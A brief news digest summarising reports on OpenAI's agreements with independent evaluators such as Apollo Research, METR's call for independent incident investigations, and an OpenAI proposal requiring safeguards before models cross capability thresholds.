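In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

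METR wants outside investigators of incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In its latest proposal, OpenAI wants all developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify how the thresholds would be enforced.
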